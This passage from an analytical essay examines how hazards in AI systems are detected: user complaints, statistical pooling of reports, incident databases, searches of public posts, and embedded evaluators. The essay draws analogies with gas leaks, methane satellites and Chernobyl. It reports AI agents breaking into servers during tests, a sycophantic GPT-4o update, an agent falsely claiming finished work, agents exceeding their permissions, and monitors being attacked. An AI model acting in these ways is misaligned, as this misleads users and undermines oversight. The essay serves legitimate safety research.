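OpenAI and Anthropic both had records of what their agents were doing, but they lost time at different points. OpenAI's staff looked into the June alert about a day after agents had taken over the internal server. Apart from the two-day pause in July, the tests then continued for another three weeks before staff stopped them for good. At Anthropic, nobody read the relevant transcripts for months, but staff stopped all the company's hacking tests on the same day they saw the first suspicious transcripts.

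More thorough log review would have shortened Anthropic's delay considerably. It would have helped OpenAI less in June, when people already knew about the activity and decided it was acceptable.

Staff can also read a correct warning and reject it. Anthropic uses automatic monitors to find flawed training tasks, such as those a model can pass by cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing new tasks faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to review every flagged task. Anthropic later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Enbridge's analysts made the same mistake on the night of the Marshall spill, after years in which most leak alarms had been harmless.

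OpenAI has responded by changing what its staff should do when they are unsure about an alert. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged staff cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the on-call staff only had to judge whether the test needed to stop, but under the new rule they would have to pause it unless they could show that the alert was a false alarm, provided the alert counted as severe enough.

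Enbridge had a similar ten-minute rule before Marshall, and its staff had grown used to exceeding it. OpenAI's rule could weaken in the same way if most pages turn out to be harmless. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page within a short time. Automatic shutdown should be easier to accept in AI testing than on a power line, because a false alarm that stops a test wastes some computing time and delays the researchers, while one that trips a feeder leaves a neighbourhood without electricity.

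## What users of AI systems can and cannot report

Chatbot users can report a fault, much as neighbours can report a smell of gas, when it shows in the answer and they can tell that it is a fault. Anybody can see that something is wrong if Thai characters appear in the middle of a reply to an English question, but most users will not notice a wrong dose of a medicine given in fluent English.

Large AI services rarely lack users who could report a fault. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By the witness formula, at least one of them will almost certainly complain about a fault, provided users can perceive it. The developer's difficulty is distinguishing complaints about a new fault from those it receives every day.

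### Faults that users noticed first

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks missed it. Offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives an update to a small group and compares their reactions with those of other users. No test before launch measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched it.

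Complaints soon spread online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes posts about ChatGPT encouraging users to stop taking their medication and validating conspiracy theories. By Sunday, three days after the rollout began, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. Dai and colleagues call users' feedback essential to this. They may be right, but OpenAI lists feedback as only one of the signals it was watching and doesn't say which signal came first.

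User feedback had also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and it says such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Users who enjoy flattery are also unlikely to report it as a problem.

Anthropic took much longer to find a less obvious fault that summer. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the company's Claude models. The first began on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Two more bugs began on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed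 traffic made the first bug much worse, and at its peak on 31 August it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users' reports were also contradictory. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so one person could get a run of bad answers while a colleague saw nothing unusual. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. A thumbs-down can therefore both signal a problem and let an engineer see the conversation.

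Similar problems arose in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
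| A new instruction told Claude to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic had made the first change because other users complained that the program seemed frozen when Claude thought for a long time. It began investigating the new complaints in early March, but at first neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the faults. Two unrelated experiments made the second fault harder to reproduce inside the company. The third change caused a 3% drop on one evaluation, which Anthropic found only when it ran a broader set. Anthropic says it was able to find the problems because of users who sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

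These users waited a long time for confirmation. Anthropic had already dealt with the first two faults by 14 April, when Fortune (2026) reported that the company had declined to answer its specific questions about the complaints on the record. The full explanation came nine days later. People who hear nothing for weeks may decide reporting is a waste of time, which would make the next fault harder to find.

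### Why one complaint proves little

AI models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a poor one the next. A single bad answer is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. A rise in complaints is better evidence, but only if it is large compared with the normal variation.

Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers a day and users normally complain about one in 1,000. Chance alone will often move the daily count about 10 above or below the usual 100. If a bug spoils 0.8% of the answers and users complain about one in 100 of those, the 800 spoiled answers produce eight complaints and the rest produce about 99, for a total of 107. Nobody would notice so small an increase. If the bug spreads to 16% of the answers, the total rises to 244, which is hard to miss. Apart from the 0.8% and the 16%, the numbers are invented, but the example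 shows how Anthropic could receive real reports for weeks without recognising them.

More traffic makes the small bug easier to detect in principle. With 100 times as many answers, the bug would add about 720 complaints to the usual 10,000, while chance would typically move the count by only about 100. But complaints also rise and fall with news coverage and new releases, and having more users does not average out those changes.

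Sorting complaints can help more than collecting extra ones. In the example, the misrouted requests would normally produce 0.8 complaints a day, so eight would stand out to anyone who counted those complaints separately. Anthropic knew reports were increasing but, by its own account, had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes.

A few reports can be enough to reveal a fault that is specific and normally very rare. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that this happened most often when people ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with full access to their computers and without protections. The model tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home folder and deleted the folder by mistake. If a developer usually receives one such report a month,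 five independent reports in a week would occur by chance about once in 200,000 weeks.

Vague complaints are much harder to resolve. In October 2025, after users complained that Codex was getting worse, its developers looked for the cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found no single large problem to explain a steady decline, only smaller faults and shifts in the agent's behaviour. The software developer Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. A developer that dismisses them will therefore often be right, like the Enbridge analysts who treated leak alarms as false.

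### Where a complaint goes

Clicking thumbs-down is the easiest way to complain about an answer, but hardly anyone does it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks and found that they rated only about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges (0.6%), including thumbs-up ratings. In a sample of 40,000 chat sessions, *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes but 15,110 instances of users repeating or rephrasing a request, or about 230 for every dislike. Not all of these indicate a fault in the answer, because some people rephrase when their first question was unclear, but a developer that looks only at the buttons will miss most of the dissatisfaction.

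Users may also think the feedback button is the wrong place to report serious problems. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback about those features. The other products' forms always had options for poor quality, such as inaccuracy, but only sometimes had options for harm, bias or offensive content, and these could be hard to find. The researchers then asked 13 eBay users to report an imagined fault. Some of those given a serious fault didn't use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons because they thought the buttons were for voting. They looked for a reporting menu or customer support instead, and some wanted to tell the chatbot itself. The sample is small and comes from one company's customers, but the mistake seems easy to make.

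A complaint to customer support contains more detail than a click, but staff may resolve it without checking whether others have the same problem. In American banking, for example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that followed from analysing them as a whole.

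*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 reporting systems and concludes that researchers who discover a flaw often do not know what to report or where, and that recipients rarely pass reports on to others who need them. It proposes a common form that can send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies.

Many users post on social media instead. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it flagged 575,000 as being about harm from AI. When the researchers checked a sample, about 30% of the flagged posts did not belong. General frustration was the most common category, at 45% of posts. Still, the method showed that complaints about AI agents leaking data or acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026, and such a rise could warn developers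 early.

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so problems that affect other groups may not appear there. Faults that make entertaining posts also get more attention on social media. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter roughly pooled reports about GPT-4o, because they showed that many people recognised the same problem. A fault that affects a small group and looks dull in a screenshot would probably not have spread.

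### Harms that users cannot see or will not report

Users often ask AI systems about things they don't know, so they can't be expected to spot every wrong answer. Even those who could check an answer do not always do so. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that people under deadline pressure, or with little at stake, passed on a chatbot's output with minimal checking instead of correcting it. Users of agents may see only the agent's account of its work, not the work itself. In Rowe and colleagues' data, an agent repeatedly told one Reddit user that a system was fully set up, but the user tested it and found that the agent had never set up part of it. Without that test, the user would not have known there was a problem to report.

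Even a careful person can miss unfair treatment. If a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, a rejected applicant cannot detect the pattern from her own result, because doing so requires comparing results for both groups.

Users who have been convinced by a chatbot that they have a special mission have no reason to click thumbs-down, because the delusion affects the judgement they would need to recognise the problem. Relatives are more likely to notice, much as a visitor may smell gas that the resident has stopped noticing. But they may not have seen the conversations, and the feedback button is in the user's account.

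According to Dai and colleagues, Reddit users began describing severe mental health crises that ChatGPT appeared to have caused in spring 2025, and journalists then wrote about them. Some of these crises had been going on for weeks, so the late-April update could not fully explain them. OpenAI withdrew that update within days but, by June, had published nothing that specifically addressed the delusions. The delusions were a harder problem to fix, and Dai and colleagues suspect that individual stories were also less persuasive than many similar posts.

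In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (The Star, 2025) and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent (Zeff, 2025). With 800 million weekly users, these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

The estimates are based on what people's conversations contained, not on complaints. They don't show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened the distress, since many of these people would have been unwell anyway. But they suggest that the cases on Reddit and in the press were a tiny fraction of the conversations worth examining.

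Developers can search for such conversations themselves, but the signs appeared in only about 0.01% of messages and are much less distinct than Thai characters in an English reply. OpenAI says they can be subtle and spread across several messages, so a monitor that checks one message at a time may miss them. Judging whether the chatbot responded well also takes expertise that most users lack. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve the model's replies.

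Users who deliberately misuse a chatbot have good reason to keep quiet about it. A person planning violence will not report that the model helped too much, and may well click thumbs-down when it refuses, so such feedback could mislead the developer. The people who might report the danger are the intended victims or people close to the user, and they may learn of the chatbot's part only after an attack.

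Lawyers can then bring such cases to the company's attention. On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) calls it the first suit of its kind by a state. The suit accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. According to the Associated Press (2026), the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and causes behavioural addiction. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the complaint cites a mass shooting at Florida State University. The suit therefore covers both harm to users, who may not have recognised it, and harm by a user, who would not have reported it.

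Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that attorneys general from several states were investigating OpenAI and had served it with a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence. OpenAI pointed to its protections for minors and for people in difficulty. The allegations are unproven, and a lawsuit usually comes long after the harm. But investigators can use a subpoena to obtain internal records that no user, relative or journalist would see, including those showing what the company already knew.

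### Pooling individual reports

Reports from many applicants might reveal unfair refusals that a single applicant could not recognize as unfair. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical test for this. People report when they believe a system has treated them badly, and the test checks whether any group accounts for a larger share of the reports than expected from its size.

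Suppose that a group makes up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but 17.5% of the reports. It is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. This might mean that the bank treats its members worse, or only that they complain more readily. If they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per unfair refusal as the average applicant, readiness to complain can explain only part of the excess. The group's risk of an unfair refusal must then be at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. In general:

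relative risk ≥ over-representation ÷ largest plausible over-reporting

An analyst who checks after every new report can catch discrimination early, but each check is another chance to mistake a random cluster for discrimination. One version of the test avoids this added risk by treating the reports as a series of imaginary bets.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and the analyst wants an alarm if its share of the reports exceeds twice that, or 20%. The analyst starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.4 for each report from the group, and multiplies it by 0.9 for each report from anyone else. If the group's true share is exactly 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the stake ever reaching 290 is then at most 1 in 290, however often the analyst checks. If the analyst tracks 29 groups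 this way and raises an alarm when any stake reaches 290, the chance of any false alarm is at most 29 / 290, or 10%.

If the group's true share is 40%, the stake grows by about 7% per report and reaches 290 after roughly 80 reports. The actual test adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive so that it can detect a real difference sooner.

Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Young men are now well known to have had a higher risk. Depending on the version and threshold, the tests identified men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, which would have been between 22 February and 20 April 2021. The betting version with a threshold of 2 needed 61 reports and would have raised the alarm on 23 March. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In early 2021, doctors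 first had to notice unusual cases among their patients, so the test would have added to their reports rather than replaced them.

Discrimination in lending took far more reports to detect. The researchers used 2019 data from three large US lenders and simulated which applicants would complain. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and looked for groups whose members were refused loans more often despite having healthy levels of debt for their income. The table shows the average number of reports the betting version needed before its first alarm, with ranges covering three assumptions about which refused applicants complain.

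| Over-representation required | Reports before the first alarm |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 403 to 638 |
| 1.4 times | 718 to 1,542 |
| 1.6 times | 1,688 to 4,157 |
| 1.8 times | 4,629 to 16,425 |

A stricter version sometimes raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. A looser version was much faster but less reliable. In one setting it needed only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged averaged just 1.05 times the normal risk.

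If 5% of refused applicants file a report, collecting 400 reports takes about 8,000 refusals, which is more practical for a national bank than for a small one. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it as reports accumulate.

The test also depends on knowing who uses the system. A lender has its applicants' details, but a chatbot company may not know what share of its users belongs to each race or age group, and without those shares it cannot tell which group is over-represented in the reports. The basic version assumes that reports arrive independently. A viral post that prompts thousands of people from one group to complain would break that assumption and could set off a false alarm.

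Underreporting is at least as great a problem. If a group is harmed at twice the average rate but reports each case half as often as average, its share of the reports matches its share of the population, and the test does not detect the disparity. People who don't know they have been harmed don't report it, so pooling reports can reveal unfair refusals only if enough of the people refused suspect unfairness and report it.

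The test would also have missed the flattery in GPT-4o if it affected all groups equally, because no group would have stood out. A developer could avoid this problem by comparing model versions or servers instead of people. In the earlier example, misrouted requests were 0.8% of the traffic but about 7% of the complaints, roughly nine times their share. But only the developer would know which server had answered each request. An outside organisation collecting the same complaints would have only the information users could give it.

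## Monitoring by third parties

A third party that only collects complaints can comment on hazards, but it learns about them after users have noticed them. To detect hazards itself, it needs its own instruments, data or access. It also needs the skill to interpret what it finds, a way to trace a hazard to the operator responsible, and a way to make that operator act.

Weakness in one of these areas can waste strength in the others. Suppose a hypothetical satellite programme detects 90% of large gas leaks, interprets 90% of those correctly and traces 90% of the correctly interpreted leaks to the right company. It can then send a useful warning about 73% of the leaks. If companies respond to 13% of the warnings, which is the actual response rate for the UN's methane alerts, about 9% of the leaks get a response. Perfect detection, interpretation and tracing would raise that only to 13%, whereas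 doubling the response rate would raise it to 19%.

### Methane leaks seen from space

Natural gas, which is mostly methane, usually contains no odorant at a remote well, and few people are nearby to notice a leak. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) looks for large leaks with its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), launched in 2023. *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, guidance for governments from the International Energy Agency (IEA), explains how the system works.

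Satellites with a wide view first detect regions with raised methane levels or plumes of more than 10 tonnes an hour. Sharper instruments, with pixels about 30 metres across, then locate the source, sometimes down to a single facility. They can detect some leaks of little more than 100 kilograms an hour, but they work less well through cloud and over snow, mountains and the open sea. Software scans each new image for plumes, and at least two experts check every candidate against the wind direction, the image quality and earlier observations of the site. Analysts then use visual imagery and ownership databases to work out which company probably runs the facility.

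UNEP sends the alert one to seven days after the satellite detects the plume. It goes to a focal point, an official the government has nominated to receive alerts. If the government has not nominated anyone, UNEP writes to the country's permanent representative and hopes the message reaches someone who can contact the operator. UNEP also directly alerts companies that belong to its methane reporting partnership.

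In June 2026, UNEP (2026) reported that MARS had issued more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries and that 13% of alerts received a response. A response means only that somebody investigated and sent information back. Verified repairs are much rarer, covering 46 sources in 13 countries by 12 November, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). That is fewer than one for every 100 alerts, but the share of leaking sites repaired must be higher because several alerts can concern the same source. One repair in Algeria ended a leak that had lasted for decades.

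Response rates depend heavily on whether someone has the job of answering alerts. In countries with a focal point, nearly a third of the sources get a response, compared with 2% in the 14 countries that have received alerts but have no focal point. The nomination itself may explain only part of the gap, since governments that care about methane are probably more likely to nominate somebody. Still, UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) quotes a UNEP director as saying that the challenge is now acting on emissions rather than finding them.

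UNEP cannot order anyone to repair a leak. Its main means of pressure is to publish its observations 30 days after sending an alert. Publicity can slowly influence even a secretive government. Satellite data from 2023 showed that Turkmenistan had more very large methane leaks than any other country, and the attention encouraged its government to engage with the UN. National Herald's *Turkmenistan begins fixing methane mega-leaks after years of scrutiny & criticism* reports that the country has since stopped eight leaks but answered only about 20% of the 192 alerts it received in a year. The IEA advises governments to give their officials clear legal authority to make operators respond.

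Even a cooperative government adds to the detection delay. On the fastest timetable the IEA recommends, officials take a day to classify the alert and another day to notify the operator, who would learn of the leak three to nine days after the satellite detected it. That delay is acceptable for a leak whose main harm is to the climate, but much too long for gas collecting under a house.

### Warning the victims of computer break-ins

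Outsiders have a better record of detecting computer intrusions. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the attacks that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. In 52% of cases the victim found the first evidence itself. In 34% an outside organisation told the victim, and in the remaining 14% the attackers did, often to demand a ransom. The share reported by outside organisations had fallen from 43% a year earlier.

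An outsider can sometimes see evidence that no single victim can. Police who seize an attacker's server may find files from dozens of companies, and a security firm that has studied one break-in may recognise traces of the same attacker elsewhere.

In Mandiant's investigations, intrusions that outsiders reported had lasted a median of 25 days, against nine days for those that victims found themselves. Outsiders tend to get the cases that the victim's own monitoring has already missed, so the longer median doesn't show that they are slow. These cases include cyber espionage, where intruders try hard to stay hidden and the median was 122 days. The figures cover only Mandiant's investigations, so they cannot show what share of all break-ins outsiders find.

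A company that learns of an intruder in its network has a strong reason to act, because it is the victim. An operator with a methane leak loses some gas, but most of the damage falls on other people. Hugging Face was the victim that noticed OpenAI's agents first, but it could not stop them. An outsider who warns only the victim of such an attack may therefore limit the damage without alerting the operator.

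### Chernobyl and the Swedish power plant

On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear power plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm because he had radioactive material on his shoes. Staff first suspected a leak from their own plant, but measurements elsewhere in Sweden also showed raised radiation. The mixture of radioactive substances pointed to a damaged reactor, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet officials at first said they knew of no accident. That evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion, Soviet television announced that a reactor had been damaged at Chernobyl, about 1,100 kilometres from Forsmark.

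The operator and the Soviet government already knew about the Chernobyl explosion, but the government had not told people downwind. The detection at Forsmark, in Sweden, alerted those people. The Swedes needed no permission to measure the fallout because it had reached their own instruments.

The detection at Forsmark was also partly luck. The alarm was there to check the plant's own workers, so the detection was closer to a report from a very well-equipped bystander than to deliberate monitoring of Soviet reactors. Few hazards spread evidence over a thousand kilometres, and an AI agent that misbehaves inside its developer's network may leave no trace that an outsider could measure.

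### AI incident databases

The best-known third parties that track AI incidents run public databases. Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, inspired by the records that help airlines learn from each other's accidents. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors review it before publication. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents the database held in March 2025. They were based on 4,743 reports that were already public, mostly from news and trade media. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate AI incidents monitor. Sidhu and colleagues note that it also detects incidents through news media.

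These databases therefore record an incident only after somebody else has noticed it and, usually, a journalist has found it worth writing about. This can greatly distort the record. Suppose AI systems contribute to 10 deaths and wrongly delete 10,000 people's files, and the press covers nine of the deaths but only one in 1,000 of the deletions. The database will contain nine deaths and 10 deletions, and a reader might conclude that the two problems are about equally common.

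Many of the incidents also come from a small number of submitters. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, looked at who had submitted the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024. The top seven entries in the list of submitters accounted for just over 70%. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which may cover many people, but four named individuals had submitted about half of the incidents.

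Richards and colleagues found that the top submitters were current or former editors of the database, so the number of reports they submitted is less suspicious than it sounds. Somebody has to go through the news, and most members of the public who submit anything do so only once. But the record then depends on what a few editors read. The outlets that supplied the most reports were all American or European, led by the *Guardian*. In AIAAIC, a similar database, 47% of incidents were listed under the United States, compared with 6% under China and 2% under India, which seems too low to reflect how many AI incidents India has.

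A database could still put pressure on operators by publishing what went wrong, but there is little sign of this so far. In 2023, the AI Incident Database began recording official responses from the companies involved, and by March 2025 only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had one. Richards and colleagues also found that incidents involving large technology companies often drew few or no formal responses, even when it was obvious which company was responsible.

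In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that companies and governments have not contributed their own incident data as he had hoped, largely because companies fear being sued. Without that data, incident databases can still show that a failure has happened before at another company, as McGregor intended, but they are poorly suited to detecting new hazards.

### Searching public posts for misbehaving agents

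Some researchers now look for incidents themselves instead of waiting for the press to report them. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project.

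The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and was limited to posts with an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation, so that there was evidence to examine. A cheap language model removed the obviously irrelevant posts, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence and that scheming or related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake.

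| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

About three-quarters of the incidents scored only 5. The only one to score 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In another case, a Gemini agent that was only supposed to plan changes reportedly started a second agent with permission to carry them out. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, though one agent deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs.

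Some of the 698 are probably false alarms. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts, and Claude agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But Claude then had to pick out a few hundred posts from 183,420. If it wrongly passed 0.2% of the irrelevant ones, that would be about 365 posts, or 41% of the 895. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low. Screenshots can also be faked, and a model that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood the request.

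Many real incidents must also be missing from the study, partly because employees often cannot publish what happens on their company's systems. The study cannot estimate how often agents misbehave, because a screenshot does not show how many similar conversations went well.

Third-party monitoring may be better at showing change. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, so general excitement about the topic doesn't fully explain the rise. The researchers note that people were also using more agents, and more capable ones, and may have become better at documenting what went wrong.

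Later figures make the trend harder to interpret. According to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory, which has the same government funder, recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had found a similar number, 319, in the month to 12 March. If the two counts used the same method, the monthly number must have fallen between March and June, and the rise in July may be partly noise.

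Searches of this kind nevertheless find incidents that the databases miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents in their study. The OECD's monitor picked up the study from press coverage, and its entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers nearly 700 cases, so anyone counting entries would record them as one incident.

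Searching posts could also be much faster than waiting for news reports, since software can collect a post within minutes. Publicity on X has sometimes led an operator to act. The researchers mention that Replit updated its coding agent in response to an incident that users first reported on X.

However, the researchers are reading public reports on X, much as Rowe and colleagues did with Reddit. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents began in internal tests, where there was no user to post a screenshot. A third party would have needed access to the companies' records to find them.

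### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, has gradually gained access to AI companies' non-public models and information. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of a risk report by Anthropic, METR used five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

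In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made more lasting arrangements. Anthropic described its arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
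| Company's power over publication | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

METR soon showed that it was willing to criticise its host. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend. In its October 2026 review, METR concluded that this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from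 the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last finding is the best argument for giving evaluators inside access. People who could read only the published report, however skilled, would have formed too favourable a view of Anthropic's monitoring. Inside access also makes it easy to trace an agent to its operator, which took nine days in the Hugging Face case. An outside review can also prompt a company to examine its own records more carefully, as when Anthropic's staff found the January break-in while preparing material for METR.

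The evaluators can see only what the company agrees to show them, a serious weakness that Forsmark did not have. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but METR can only advise and publish, while a bank regulator can order changes. Unless a law requires the audit, a company that dislikes the results could presumably decline to renew the arrangement, and evaluators who want to keep their access may hesitate to judge it harshly. METR's October review suggests that this pressure hasn't silenced it so far.

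Companies that refuse access altogether may also look better than those that grant it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that METR found in companies' public documents, 21 in Anthropic's and three in OpenAI's. Anthropic's models may misbehave more often, but the company may also look harder and publish more, just as a pipeline operator with better sensors detects more leaks. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

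The evaluators are also too few to find most incidents by reading transcripts themselves. If each of the six at Anthropic reviewed 100 transcripts a day for 250 days, together they would read 150,000 in a year. That is 0.03% of the 481 million that Anthropic searched in August, so they would almost certainly miss an incident confined to a single run. They can do far more by checking whether the company's automatic monitors work.

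Evaluators could estimate how many incidents the monitoring team catches by planting staged ones without telling it. If they planted 50 and the monitors caught 40, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a margin of error from about 67% to 89%. The staged incidents would have to resemble the ones that matter, but evaluators can only plant the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything its staff fail to imagine could go untested at both companies.

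## Incentives and legal duties to report

People who notice a hazard by smell, from an alarm or during an audit may still not report it, because reporting takes time and can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a job, while most of the benefit goes to others. Governments can protect people who report hazards or penalize those who don't. US aviation rules protect pilots who report their own mistakes, while the first AI laws mostly threaten companies with fines for failing to report.

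### The reporter's choice

Someone who weighed up the choice coldly would report a hazard if

(chance that the report helps × good it would do) + reward > effort + (chance of punishment × cost of punishment)

Punishment here includes blame, retaliation by an employer, lawsuits and lost business. The good a report would do affects the decision to report only as far as the reporter cares about it. Confidentiality makes punishment less likely, and immunity makes it less severe.

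A bystander who phones about a fallen wire risks almost nothing, so the decision depends mainly on the effort and on whether the call seems likely to help. Outside researchers who find a flaw in an AI model have a harder time because, according to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, they have no legal protection and often don't know where to send a report. The paper recommends that developers offer safe harbours, which are promises not to take action against people who test their systems in good faith.

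An employee usually knows more than a bystander and has more to lose by reporting. Suppose an engineer who earns $150,000 a year thinks there is a 20% chance that reporting a hazard to a regulator will cost her a year's pay. Her expected loss is $30,000, and the people she would protect are strangers. A law against retaliation reduces her expected loss only if she expects to win her case.

People who cause damage also have to consider whether anyone will trace it to them. A digger driver who ruptures a gas main is easy to trace because he is at the scene, and he is in danger himself. That may help explain why those who caused a release were the first to identify it in 6% to 12% of the US pipeline incidents. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace for half a minute may never be contacted about it.

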